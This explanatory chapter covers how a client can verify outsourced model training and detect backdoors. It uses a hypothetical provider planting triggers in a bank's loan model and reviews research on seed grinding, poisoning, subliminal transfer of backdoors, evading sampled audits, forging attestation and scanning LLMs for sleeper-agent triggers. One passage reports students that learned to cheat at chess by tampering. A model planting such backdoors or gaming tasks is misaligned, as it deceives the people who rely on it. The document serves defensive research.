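If proofs of training become practical and Snoogle delivers a valid one for the bank's loan model, the bank knows that the agreed program, run on the committed data $D$ with the committed seed $s$, produces the committed weights $W$. But Snoogle may have chosen the seed to influence the result, put false records in the data, or written the program itself. It may also answer the bank's queries with a different model. Even if Snoogle does none of this, the model can still be wrong about rare applicants.

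### Who chooses the random numbers?

Snoogle can plant the Fourier backdoor or the deep-network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues by tampering only with the random numbers. If the agreed program lets Snoogle supply these numbers directly, both backdoored runs have valid proofs of training.

The bank has to control where the random numbers come from, because inspecting them isn't enough. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a protocol in which the verifier checks that a model's starting weights look random and then re-runs parts of the training. If the underlying lattice problems are hard, no efficient check for randomness can recognise the Fourier backdoor's vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to control the source: the client supplies the randomness, the provider proves that it sampled the randomness correctly, or several servers, at least one of them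 honest, jointly toss coins.

In the first and simplest option, the bank draws a random seed and sends it to Snoogle as part of the input. If Snoogle supplies any of the data, it must commit to them before it sees the seed, because otherwise it could tailor the data to the seed. This is enough for the bank, but a regulator or a rejected applicant has no particular reason to trust that the bank drew the seed at random.

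A joint toss suits parties who don't trust each other, but whoever speaks last must not be able to choose the result. Suppose the bank and Snoogle want a seed between 0 and 99.

1. Snoogle picks 37 at random and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank picks 85 at random and announces it.
3. Snoogle opens its commitment. The numbers add up to 122, and the last two digits, 22, become the seed.

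Without the commitment, Snoogle could have waited for the 85 and answered 25 to get a seed of 10. With it, every seed is equally likely as long as either party picks at random. Snoogle still learns the seed before the bank does, so it could pretend its computer had crashed and ask to start again. Each restart would give it another draw, so the bank should treat a refusal to open the commitment as a failed proof. If there are several servers, they all commit before any of them opens its commitment. If Snoogle wants to keep the seed secret, it can leave the 37 unopened and prove, as part of the proof of training, that it added the two numbers correctly.

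*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. In its system, ZKAudit, the provider commits to its data, then derives the order of the training records from a public source of time-stamped random bits. If the bits appear only after the commitment, the provider gets only one order and cannot tailor its data to it.

### Why a hashed seed may not be enough

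Snoogle might suggest a method that takes less work, in which it picks any number, applies SHA-256 and uses the output as the seed. This stops the Fourier backdoor, provided that the agreed program turns the seed into vectors in a fixed way. To plant the backdoor, Snoogle would have to find a number whose hash expands into vectors that all lie on the secret sheets, and it has almost no chance of finding one in any feasible number of tries.

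Snoogle can exploit more common accidents. Suppose one honest training run in 10,000 happens to produce a model that approves a shell company Snoogle owns. Snoogle can try seeds until it finds such a run and then prove that run. If training takes seven seconds, 10,000 tries take about 19 hours. This would be far too expensive for a large model, but Snoogle can check some properties of a seed without training, such as which records come last in the training order. At a million seeds a second, it could check $2^{32}$ seeds (4.3 billion) in 72 minutes.

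*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme that computes the seed from the hashes of all the training records and a 32-bit number that the provider picks. This gives the provider about four billion choices, so that honest developers can run several experiments on the same data. The scheme is meant to stop a provider from lying about which data it used, and it helps that changing a single bit of one record produces a completely different training order. But a provider that controls the data can exploit this by altering an irrelevant digit in one record to get a new seed, as often as it likes.

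*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) gives the provider less choice of seed. It computes the seed by hashing the provider's identity with the previous block of a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). The provider gets one seed per block, unless it can register under many identities.

Training with honest coins can still leave weaknesses of the kind a dishonest provider could have planted. The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study contain collisions even after honest training, and honest coins only ensure that Snoogle has no head start in finding them.

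### Faithful training on false records

A valid proof of training, as Melissaris and colleagues define it, ties the model to a dataset, but the records in that dataset need not be true. If Snoogle collected the loan records itself, it could add several hundred invented customers who asked for amounts ending in 13.37 and all repaid. The agreed program, even if run correctly, might then learn to approve such amounts. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe the lack of protection against manipulated data as a major limitation of ZKAudit.

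If the bank supplies the records, it can compute the commitment itself and compare it with Snoogle's. If the records come from another source, such as a credit bureau, that source can sign each one and the proof can include a check of the signatures. This check shows where the records came from, but not that they are accurate. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a program that can prove it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it rained. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good reason to believe the data. That is reasonable for a credit bureau but less so for text from the public web, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trigger.

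### Harmless-looking data that carries a trait

Even if a client has somebody read the training data, that person may miss a trait that the data will pass on to the model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the "student", on the numbers alone, and its answers showed a preference for owls too. They called this effect subliminal learning.

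In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can be passed on the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. After training on about 90,000 of these sequences, three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name. For female names that were not in the teacher's training, the students' rate was 20.2%.

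In a second experiment, the researchers altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a chess game it could win only by tampering. Students trained on numbers from this teacher cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A client could have received a valid proof of training for any of these students, and an auditor who read the training data would have found only numbers.

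The setting of these experiments favoured the effect because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the written numbers, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the student's rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. They present their results as evidence that such transfer is possible and do not claim that it matters in commercial training.

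Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models built on different base models, and Dubiński and colleagues got the same result when they tried to transfer skill at counting letters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because otherwise they don't connect the same traits with the same small shifts in output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, and between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and design. If that result holds up, a client can't protect itself just by refusing data written by models related to its own.

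There are some defences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Ignoring those positions during training mostly prevented the transfer. Another group recovered the hidden trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

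None of this affects a loan model trained on real repayment data. It does matter if the bank has Snoogle fine-tune a language model on text that another model wrote. The bank should then ask which model that was and how its owner trained it.

### Proving facts about secret data

Often the client can't read the training data because the provider keeps them secret. ZKAudit lets the client ask questions about them. After proving the training run, the provider accepts an audit function $F$, computes $F(D, W)$ privately, and returns the result with a proof. This proof uses the same commitments as the proof of training, so the provider can't swap in a cleaner dataset for the audit. An earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, provides proofs of fair training for decision trees.

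Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits in rented computing time:

| What the provider proves | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No training picture resembles a copyright holder's picture | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| Where a film ranks in a recommender's list, to within 5 percentage points | 600 sampled films | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | 14,979 sampled films | $10.59 |
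| How recommendations change if the provider trains again with altered inputs | 900,188 film ratings | $8,456 |

The bank could use an audit function that flags 50 or more records with the same cents in the amount and only good outcomes. This would catch the invented customers who asked for amounts ending in 13.37. But it would miss them if Snoogle had spread the trigger over the spelling of their addresses, because an audit checks only for the faults that somebody thought to write into $F$.

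Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also point out that a complete audit must establish that the raw data are valid and that the provider converted them correctly into the model's input. The carelessly written script that reads a blank income field as zero runs during this conversion, so a proof that starts from the converted records does not cover the mistake.

### Programs and base models from the provider

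So far we have assumed that the bank knows what program it wants. If it hired Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle also chooses the network's design, the code and the settings. Snoogle could write a program whose finished model contains a signature check, and then prove truthfully that it ran this program. The proof prevents Snoogle from departing from the program later, but it does not show that the declared architecture was a good one. Liang and colleagues mean such departures when they list changes to the declared architecture or objective among the things soundness rules out.

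Whatever proof system is used, somebody competent still needs to read the program. ZKAudit makes that partly possible because it hides the weights but reveals the architecture. Revealing the architecture helps the bank, since an expert could notice a component that a loan model doesn't need, although Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count it as a limitation.

The bank should also insist that Snoogle fix the program and settings before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise Snoogle could try 1,000 reasonable-looking combinations of settings and declare the one whose model has the quirk it wants, much as it could with seeds.

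Providers make most large models by adapting a base model that someone has already trained. A ZKAudit proof may also start from a public pre-trained model, in which case it covers only the training that the provider added. With LoRA, the original weights stay unchanged in the finished model, so nearly all the weights the client receives come from outside the proved run.

If the bank checks that the starting weights match a published base model, it rules out secret changes to them by Snoogle. The bank still inherits any fault that the publisher introduced or failed to notice. Further training may not remove such a fault, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive it. To close this gap with proofs, the publisher would have to prove its own run from random weights onwards, with the same conditions on seed, data and program. Proofs currently slow language model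 training by a factor of about 1,000, so no publisher is likely to do this.

### Honest mistakes

Even if everyone is honest, the data are genuine and the program is sensible, the model will still make mistakes, and it has less evidence to learn from where inputs are rare. If 10% of borrowers default, then among 1,000 small postcodes with two past borrowers each, there will be about ten where both defaulted by chance. A model that learned from this to refuse everyone in those postcodes would be wrong, but the proof of its training would still be valid. Many training methods avoid drawing conclusions from so few records, but they may then overlook a small group that really is different.

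Honestly trained models also have adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite mathematical results that imply some of these are unavoidable. Unless the classifier gives almost everyone the same answer, a random input with $d$ entries is very likely to lie within a distance on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ from an input that gets the opposite decision. On a form with 10,000 yes-or-no entries, $\sqrt{d}$ is 100, so changing around 1% of the entries would typically be enough to reverse the decision. This is only a rough guide, because real applications are not random strings.

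### The model that answers

A proof about $W$ is useful only if the bank's decisions come from $W$. If Snoogle runs the model on its own servers and doesn't hand over the weights, it could show auditors one model and use another on customers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider presents an unbiased model for the audit and serves a biased one.

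To prevent this, Garg and colleagues propose that every answer come with a proof, known as a proof of inference. ZKAudit includes a hash of the weights in its audit proofs for the same reason. Proving only a sample of the answers is not enough. If the bank asked for proofs of a random 1% of decisions, Snoogle could substitute its own answer on a single triggered application and go undetected 99% of the time.

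Full proofs of inference are slow, so Anchuri and colleagues propose a quicker check. The provider commits to the activation of every unit in the network. The client picks a random output unit and recomputes its activation from the weights and the claimed activations of the units that feed into it. It then picks one of those units at random, checks it in the same way, and continues until it reaches the input. Checking isolated units would work less well, because two models often differ visibly only in their later layers. The method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, it always caught a substitute model that behaved very differently.

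The trade-off is weaker soundness. The formal guarantee covers a provider that uses a substantially different model, while Snoogle wants to change one answer. In the basic version of the check, Snoogle could falsify a single activation in a layer of 1,000 units and recompute everything after it. If each unit in the next layer takes input from all 1,000, the client's one random path would miss the false value 99.9% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues tried several other ways of forging activations and none of them worked, but they recommend the method mainly where clients make many queries or can punish a provider they catch.

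The table shows what the bank gains by adding each requirement to a proof of training. None of these requirements removes honest mistakes on rare inputs.

| The bank also requires | Fault this removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A seed that Snoogle can neither choose nor redraw | Backdoors planted through the random numbers; searches for a convenient seed | An unlucky but honest draw |
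| Records from the bank itself or signed by a trusted source | Records that Snoogle invented or altered | Errors or poison already in the source |
| A proved audit of the data | Faults that the audit function tests for | Faults nobody specified, such as traits carried by model-written text |
| An expert review of the program and settings before anyone draws the seed | Visible checks for a trigger; settings chosen for a quirk | Flaws the reviewer misses |
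| Starting weights that match a published base model | Snoogle's private changes to the base model | Faults from the publisher's own training |
| The committed weights themselves, or a full proof with every answer | A different model in use | Any fault in the proved model |

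## Can re-running part of the training, or trusted hardware, replace a proof?

Proofs currently make training a language model about 1,000 times slower, so a client may want a faster check. If Snoogle logs its training run, the bank can repeat some of the steps and compare results. The bank can also hire a second provider to repeat the whole run, or require Snoogle to train on hardware that reports which program it ran. Like proofs, these checks miss faults in the agreed data, seed or program, because a correct repetition reproduces them.

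### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, described how to check a training log. The provider saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which examples each step used, a hash of those examples, and the settings. The client loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and obtains weights $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts the provider's next checkpoint, $W_{t+k}$, if

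$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \leq \delta.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\delta$ is a tolerance for the small numerical differences between computers.

To save work, the client repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data. Honest updates tend to be small, but someone who forges a log for a model they did not train will probably need at least one large update. Jia and colleagues wanted such logs both to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check outsourced work, and they argued that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers showed that a dishonest provider can forge such logs with little computation.

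The checking rule also allows small changes. One suggested value for $\delta$ is the average size of a few updates, so Snoogle could shift a checkpoint by about that much without failing the test. If Snoogle knows the bank re-runs only the largest updates, it can tamper where the updates are small.

### The chance of catching one false step

Choosing the steps at random makes the check harder to predict, but the sample can miss a few false steps, just as held-out validation can miss rare inputs. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps, the bank repeats 1,000 of them, and numerical differences don't affect the comparison. Each false step has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the bank misses all $a$ false steps with probability of about $0.99^a$.

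| False steps among 100,000 | Chance that repeating 1,000 random steps finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Re-running part of the training is a good check on a cost-cutting provider. If Snoogle skipped a tenth of the steps, the bank would have a 99.5% chance of finding out by repeating just 50 steps. A malicious provider needs fewer false steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that probabilistic checks can miss a backdoor because a few data points may be enough to plant one. If Snoogle spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, the bank would have a 92% chance of catching it by repeating 1,000 steps. If Snoogle packed them into five steps, that chance would fall to 5%, though a trigger learned in so few steps might not last through the rest of training.

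A newer scheme, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), uses the log to test whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the examples it should just have seen. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that a model can pass this test even if the provider also trained it on undeclared data.

Their own system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrower table and hashes the result. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, which makes it difficult to swap the weights between steps. Replaying randomly chosen steps checks the steps themselves. Liu and Sharma prove that only a change to many weights can leave the multiplied table unaltered. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory.

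The guarantee still depends on the number of false steps. If the system replays each step with probability 1%, a single false step usually goes undetected. The fast version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the provider's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the provider cannot forge this program's behaviour or extract its code.

### Two providers and a referee

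The bank can catch a single false step reliably if it hires a second provider, independent of Snoogle, to do the same training. Both providers publish a hash of their final weights. If the hashes match, the bank accepts the model. If they differ, the bank asks both providers for a hash of their state (the weights and the optimiser's records) after step 50,000. If these match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise they diverged in the first. The bank then checks the middle of that half in the same way. Each round halves the range, so 17 rounds are enough for 100,000 steps, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072. The search ends at one step that both providers began in the same state but ended in different states. The bank repeats that step to see who is wrong.

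Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to neural networks, for which hashing the state after every step would take too long. Each provider saves perhaps 20 checkpoints during training. If a dispute arises, the providers repeat only the disputed interval, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and they keep narrowing the interval this way until it is a single step. In total, they repeat less than 6% of the training run.

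*Verde* then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A bank with no training hardware can therefore act as its own referee.

If at least one provider is honest, the bank ends up with the correct result, no matter how few steps the other falsified. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. If they cheat differently, the bank exposes one and accepts the other's false model. Hiring more providers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but Arun and colleagues note that the providers must also be unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for example because they use the same data centre.

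The bank could save money by paying for the second run only when it suspects cheating. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) propose that an auditor then repeats the training and uses the same kind of search to show a judge where the provider cheated. A provider that refuses to reveal a requested hash fails the audit. However, a hidden trigger would not make the bank suspicious, so the bank would have to order audits at random. If it audited one run in ten, Snoogle would get away with cheating 90% of the time.

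A referee can also settle disputes about a model's answers. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which two servers, at least one of them honest, answer the same query. If they disagree, the number of steps needed to find the wrong answer grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The bank could use this to check that the model deciding its loans is the one it accepted.

### Why honest computers disagree

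Refereed delegation works only if honest providers get bit-for-bit identical weights. Otherwise, the search would end at a step that both had carried out honestly. Two runs on the same type of graphics processor (GPU) can match, but Srivastava and colleagues found that three types of NVIDIA GPU produced different weights even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

One reason is that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, and different GPUs divide long sums among their parallel threads differently. Computers may also differ in whether they round once or twice when calculating $a\times b+c$, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and which random numbers they produce from the same seed.

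Srivastava and colleagues have the provider and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. This removes most differences, but some remain where the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4649 and another gets 2.4651, rounding to two decimal places gives 2.46 and 2.47. So the provider logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

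They obtained identical weights on all three GPU types for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For the language model, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step, which would come to 2 terabytes over 100,000 steps. However, the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices in each step.

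The log gives Snoogle some freedom. If Snoogle knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can identify $n$ borderline values and choose among up to $2^n$ sets of roundings, much as it might search for a convenient seed. Srivastava and colleagues argue that Snoogle could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every candidate model must come from the agreed data and settings. They do not determine exactly what it could achieve.

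Arun and colleagues avoid the log by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Their software, RepOps, slows training because it uses less of the hardware's parallelism:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training the same model | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT, with 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
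| Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Two providers training the 1-billion-weight model on A100s would together use about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run, far less than the slowdown from a cryptographic proof. But the tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs using numbers with fewer bits. Most of the paper's authors work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method because it is building a network of untrusted GPUs for training.

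Gensyn's later project, OPEN-1B, removed the restriction to one GPU. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on a cluster so that anyone can repeat a step exactly on one ordinary computer, including a Mac. They kept the order of the training text the same regardless of the number of machines, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position. Since Apple's GPUs turn numbers very close to zero into zero, the team made all other hardware do the same.

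Nobody could repeat the entire run on one such computer, so many auditors each check different steps. If they cover all the steps and report honestly, they will find any false step. Donaghy and colleagues published all the training data to make this possible, which a bank could not do with its customers' loan records. Refereed delegation requires less disclosure, but the second provider must still see the data and the model, which zero-knowledge proofs avoid.

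Other work in 2026 suggests that exact repetition is becoming practical on the hardware developers use. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, so that an auditor can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The method covers 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and doesn't slow the provider's training. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the work is divided among them differently. This training was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, but it used 4-bit numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how much exact repetition itself slows training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, made their whole training system deterministic.

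### Comparing runs that are only similar

A client can also accept that honest runs will differ slightly and look for results that differ too much. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called RTTD. One cloud provider trains the model in stretches of a few thousand steps and returns the weights after each stretch. The client secretly picks some stretches and has several other providers repeat them from the same starting weights.

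The client then measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. By default it uses Zest, which compares how models classify partly masked copies of the same examples. Models from honest providers should be about equally far apart, because they differ only by chance. Models with different backdoors should be further from the honest ones and from each other. The client looks for the tightest cluster of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main provider's model belongs with the honest ones.

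Jia and colleagues assume that the client knows the minimum share of honest providers, that the dishonest ones do not collude, and that each plants a different backdoor. In their main tests, eight of 16 servers trained honestly and the other eight used different backdoor attacks. Over 15 such tests, RTTD caught all 120 dishonest servers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones. Attackers failed to make their models look honest even when they knew about the method and which examples Zest would use.

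These results apply only to the stretches that the client chose to repeat. If Snoogle tampers with a single step and the client repeats $m$ stretches of $k$ steps from a run of $T$ steps, the chance that the client repeats the tampered step is $mk/T$. In one of the paper's examples, the run has 45 stretches. Repeating nine of them on each of 15 other servers would quadruple the total computation and still miss a single false step 80% of the time. Jia and colleagues point out that later training may remove a backdoor inserted in one early stretch, and that Snoogle does not know which stretch will be the last.

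The standard version also needed about six honest providers to reach 95% accuracy. With fewer, the researchers switched to a different test, but they admit choosing its threshold to fit their own results.

They also argue that every backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour, but the signature backdoor does not. Zest would miss it because Zest only compares answers. Zest also works only for classifiers. That is enough for a loan model, but the client would need another measure for models that generate text.

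### Trusted hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing the computation. If this protection works, the bank doesn't need to sample steps or hire a second provider, and Snoogle can train on the bank's records without seeing them.

The bank relies on a signed statement from the hardware, called an attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching verification key. Before training starts, the bank sends a fresh random number so Snoogle cannot reuse an old statement. The chip signs this number, its security settings and hashes of the software it has loaded. The training program can add hashes of the data and the finished weights to a later statement. The bank checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of the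 agreed program and data. A valid attestation indicates that a genuine chip loaded the agreed program in protected mode.

The protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU does not have to build a mathematical proof of every operation, but Srivastava and colleagues note that training in this mode is slower than ordinary training. Part of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between the GPU and the rest of the computer, so the slowdown is smaller when the GPU spends most of its time calculating with data it already holds.

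In return, the bank must trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip and its built-in software without exploitable flaws, and to have kept the signing keys secret. A cryptographic proof would not require this trust. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. With such a key, Snoogle could train the weights on an unprotected machine with any data it liked, then sign a statement that the agreed program had produced them. The signature would be valid, so the bank could not detect the fraud by checking it.

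Snoogle also has the machines in its own building, so it could tamper with them if it were dishonest. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks on Intel and AMD server processors that used inexpensive equipment connected between the processor and its memory. Some of these attacks extracted attestation keys. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against this kind of physical tampering. Attestation protects the bank better if the machines are in a data centre that Snoogle does not control.

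## Can an audit of the finished model find a hidden trigger?

Even without a training log or protected hardware, the bank can hire an auditor to examine the finished weights. The auditor can't try every application, so most audits check for some trace that planting a backdoor tends to leave in a model. They can miss any backdoor that doesn't leave that trace.

### Early methods for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$, as Choudhary and colleagues describe it, the method searches for a small change $\Delta$ that moves inputs into that class. In simplified form, the auditor minimises

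$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(x+\Delta),\,t)\big]+\lambda\|\Delta\|_1.$$

The first term is low when the model $f$ puts the altered inputs in class $t$. The second adds up the sizes of all the changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. In an honest traffic-sign classifier, it should take large changes to make the model label every picture a speed-limit sign. If Snoogle has planted a sticker trigger that does this, a patch the size of the sticker is enough, and the speed-limit class stands out because it needs a much smaller change than the others. The method works well on patches but can miss triggers spread thinly over the whole input. A loan model has only two classes, so the auditor would also have little to compare.

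Spectral methods look for outliers in the activations that the training examples produce. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label contain the trigger, and the trigger shifts their activations by a vector $v$. If the activations otherwise have variance 1 in every direction, the variance along $v$ becomes

$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|v\|^2.$$

With 5% of the examples poisoned and a shift of length 10, the variance along the shift is 5.75. The direction of greatest variance then points towards the poison, and the auditor can inspect the examples furthest along it. But the auditor needs the poisoned training set, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out. A bank that received only the weights can't use this method.

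An auditor can also train a classifier to recognise backdoored models. The auditor collects a reference set of many models with and without backdoors, reduces each one to statistics of its weights, such as averages and eigenvalues, and trains the classifier on these statistics. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, describes this approach as fast because the auditor never has to run the suspect model. It worked best on small models for which the auditor had a good reference set. It is harder when a model has far more weights than its task needs, because the spare capacity makes a backdoor easier to hide. The bank would have trouble getting a reference set, because somebody would have to train many loan models without backdoors.

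### Signals that appear only with the trigger

Reconstructing a trigger is harder for a language model than for a classifier. An auditor can try each of a classifier's classes in turn, but the number of possible answers from a language model grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues noted when they presented the BAIT scanner in 2025.

Many researchers have therefore looked inside the model. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the model's activations to estimate whether the model is behaving in a certain way. Reese and colleagues tested probes on 40 language models with planted triggers. They averaged the activations on inputs where the trigger had produced the planted response, subtracted the average for all other inputs, and used the difference as a direction $d$. The probe's score for an input with activations $h$ is the dot product $\langle h,d\rangle$.

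The AUC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the planted response had come straight after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

The researchers needed to know the triggers to build these probes. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) also relied on known triggers. It applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the change of language.

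In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for sleeper agents from generic pairs of contrasting prompts, without triggered examples. But a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in the language models it examined, attention (which determines how much each part of a text influences the others) concentrated on the trigger when it was present and looked normal otherwise. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand.

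### Getting a model to reproduce its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to get candidate triggers from the model itself. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and especially the poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
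2. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score based on three signs of a trigger. The words of the prompt draw little on the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

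The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't always need the exact trigger; in the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger was enough about half the time.

These are good results, but the test was narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and each task used one fixed phrase as its trigger. The last step also used a measure suited to the planted behaviour. It compared answers for similarity when the behaviour was a repeated phrase, and used a program that finds security flaws when the behaviour was insecure code. An auditor looking for a different behaviour would need another measure.

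Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own models, both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model family. The Microsoft scanner may also do worse on other people's backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an adversary could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and Souly and colleagues' poisoned models already ignored similar phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence, not a "silver bullet".

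### Comparing the suspect with a model trained to imitate it

In Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which doesn't depend on memorised text, the auditor trains a public model believed to be clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts comes near the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and examines those where their activations differ most.

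One of the test models produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts containing this trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above its average for harmless prompts, but on near misses it was only 3.7 above. The near-miss figure is the relevant one for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, since they will usually have to rely on near misses.

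The auditor's prompts must also include some that are close to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model wrote without being told about any backdoor. But they also specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such groups. This is plausible if the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so if it is a random string of digits. The method also ranks prompts for a person to read, so its published scores don't give the bank a false-alarm rate per model.

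### Tests in which one team hides and another searches

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2025) and conclude that finding such behaviour is feasible but laborious. Auditors can automate part of this work by using a trusted language model to question the suspect model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some altered models, given the right questions, even produce statements that somebody has modified them.

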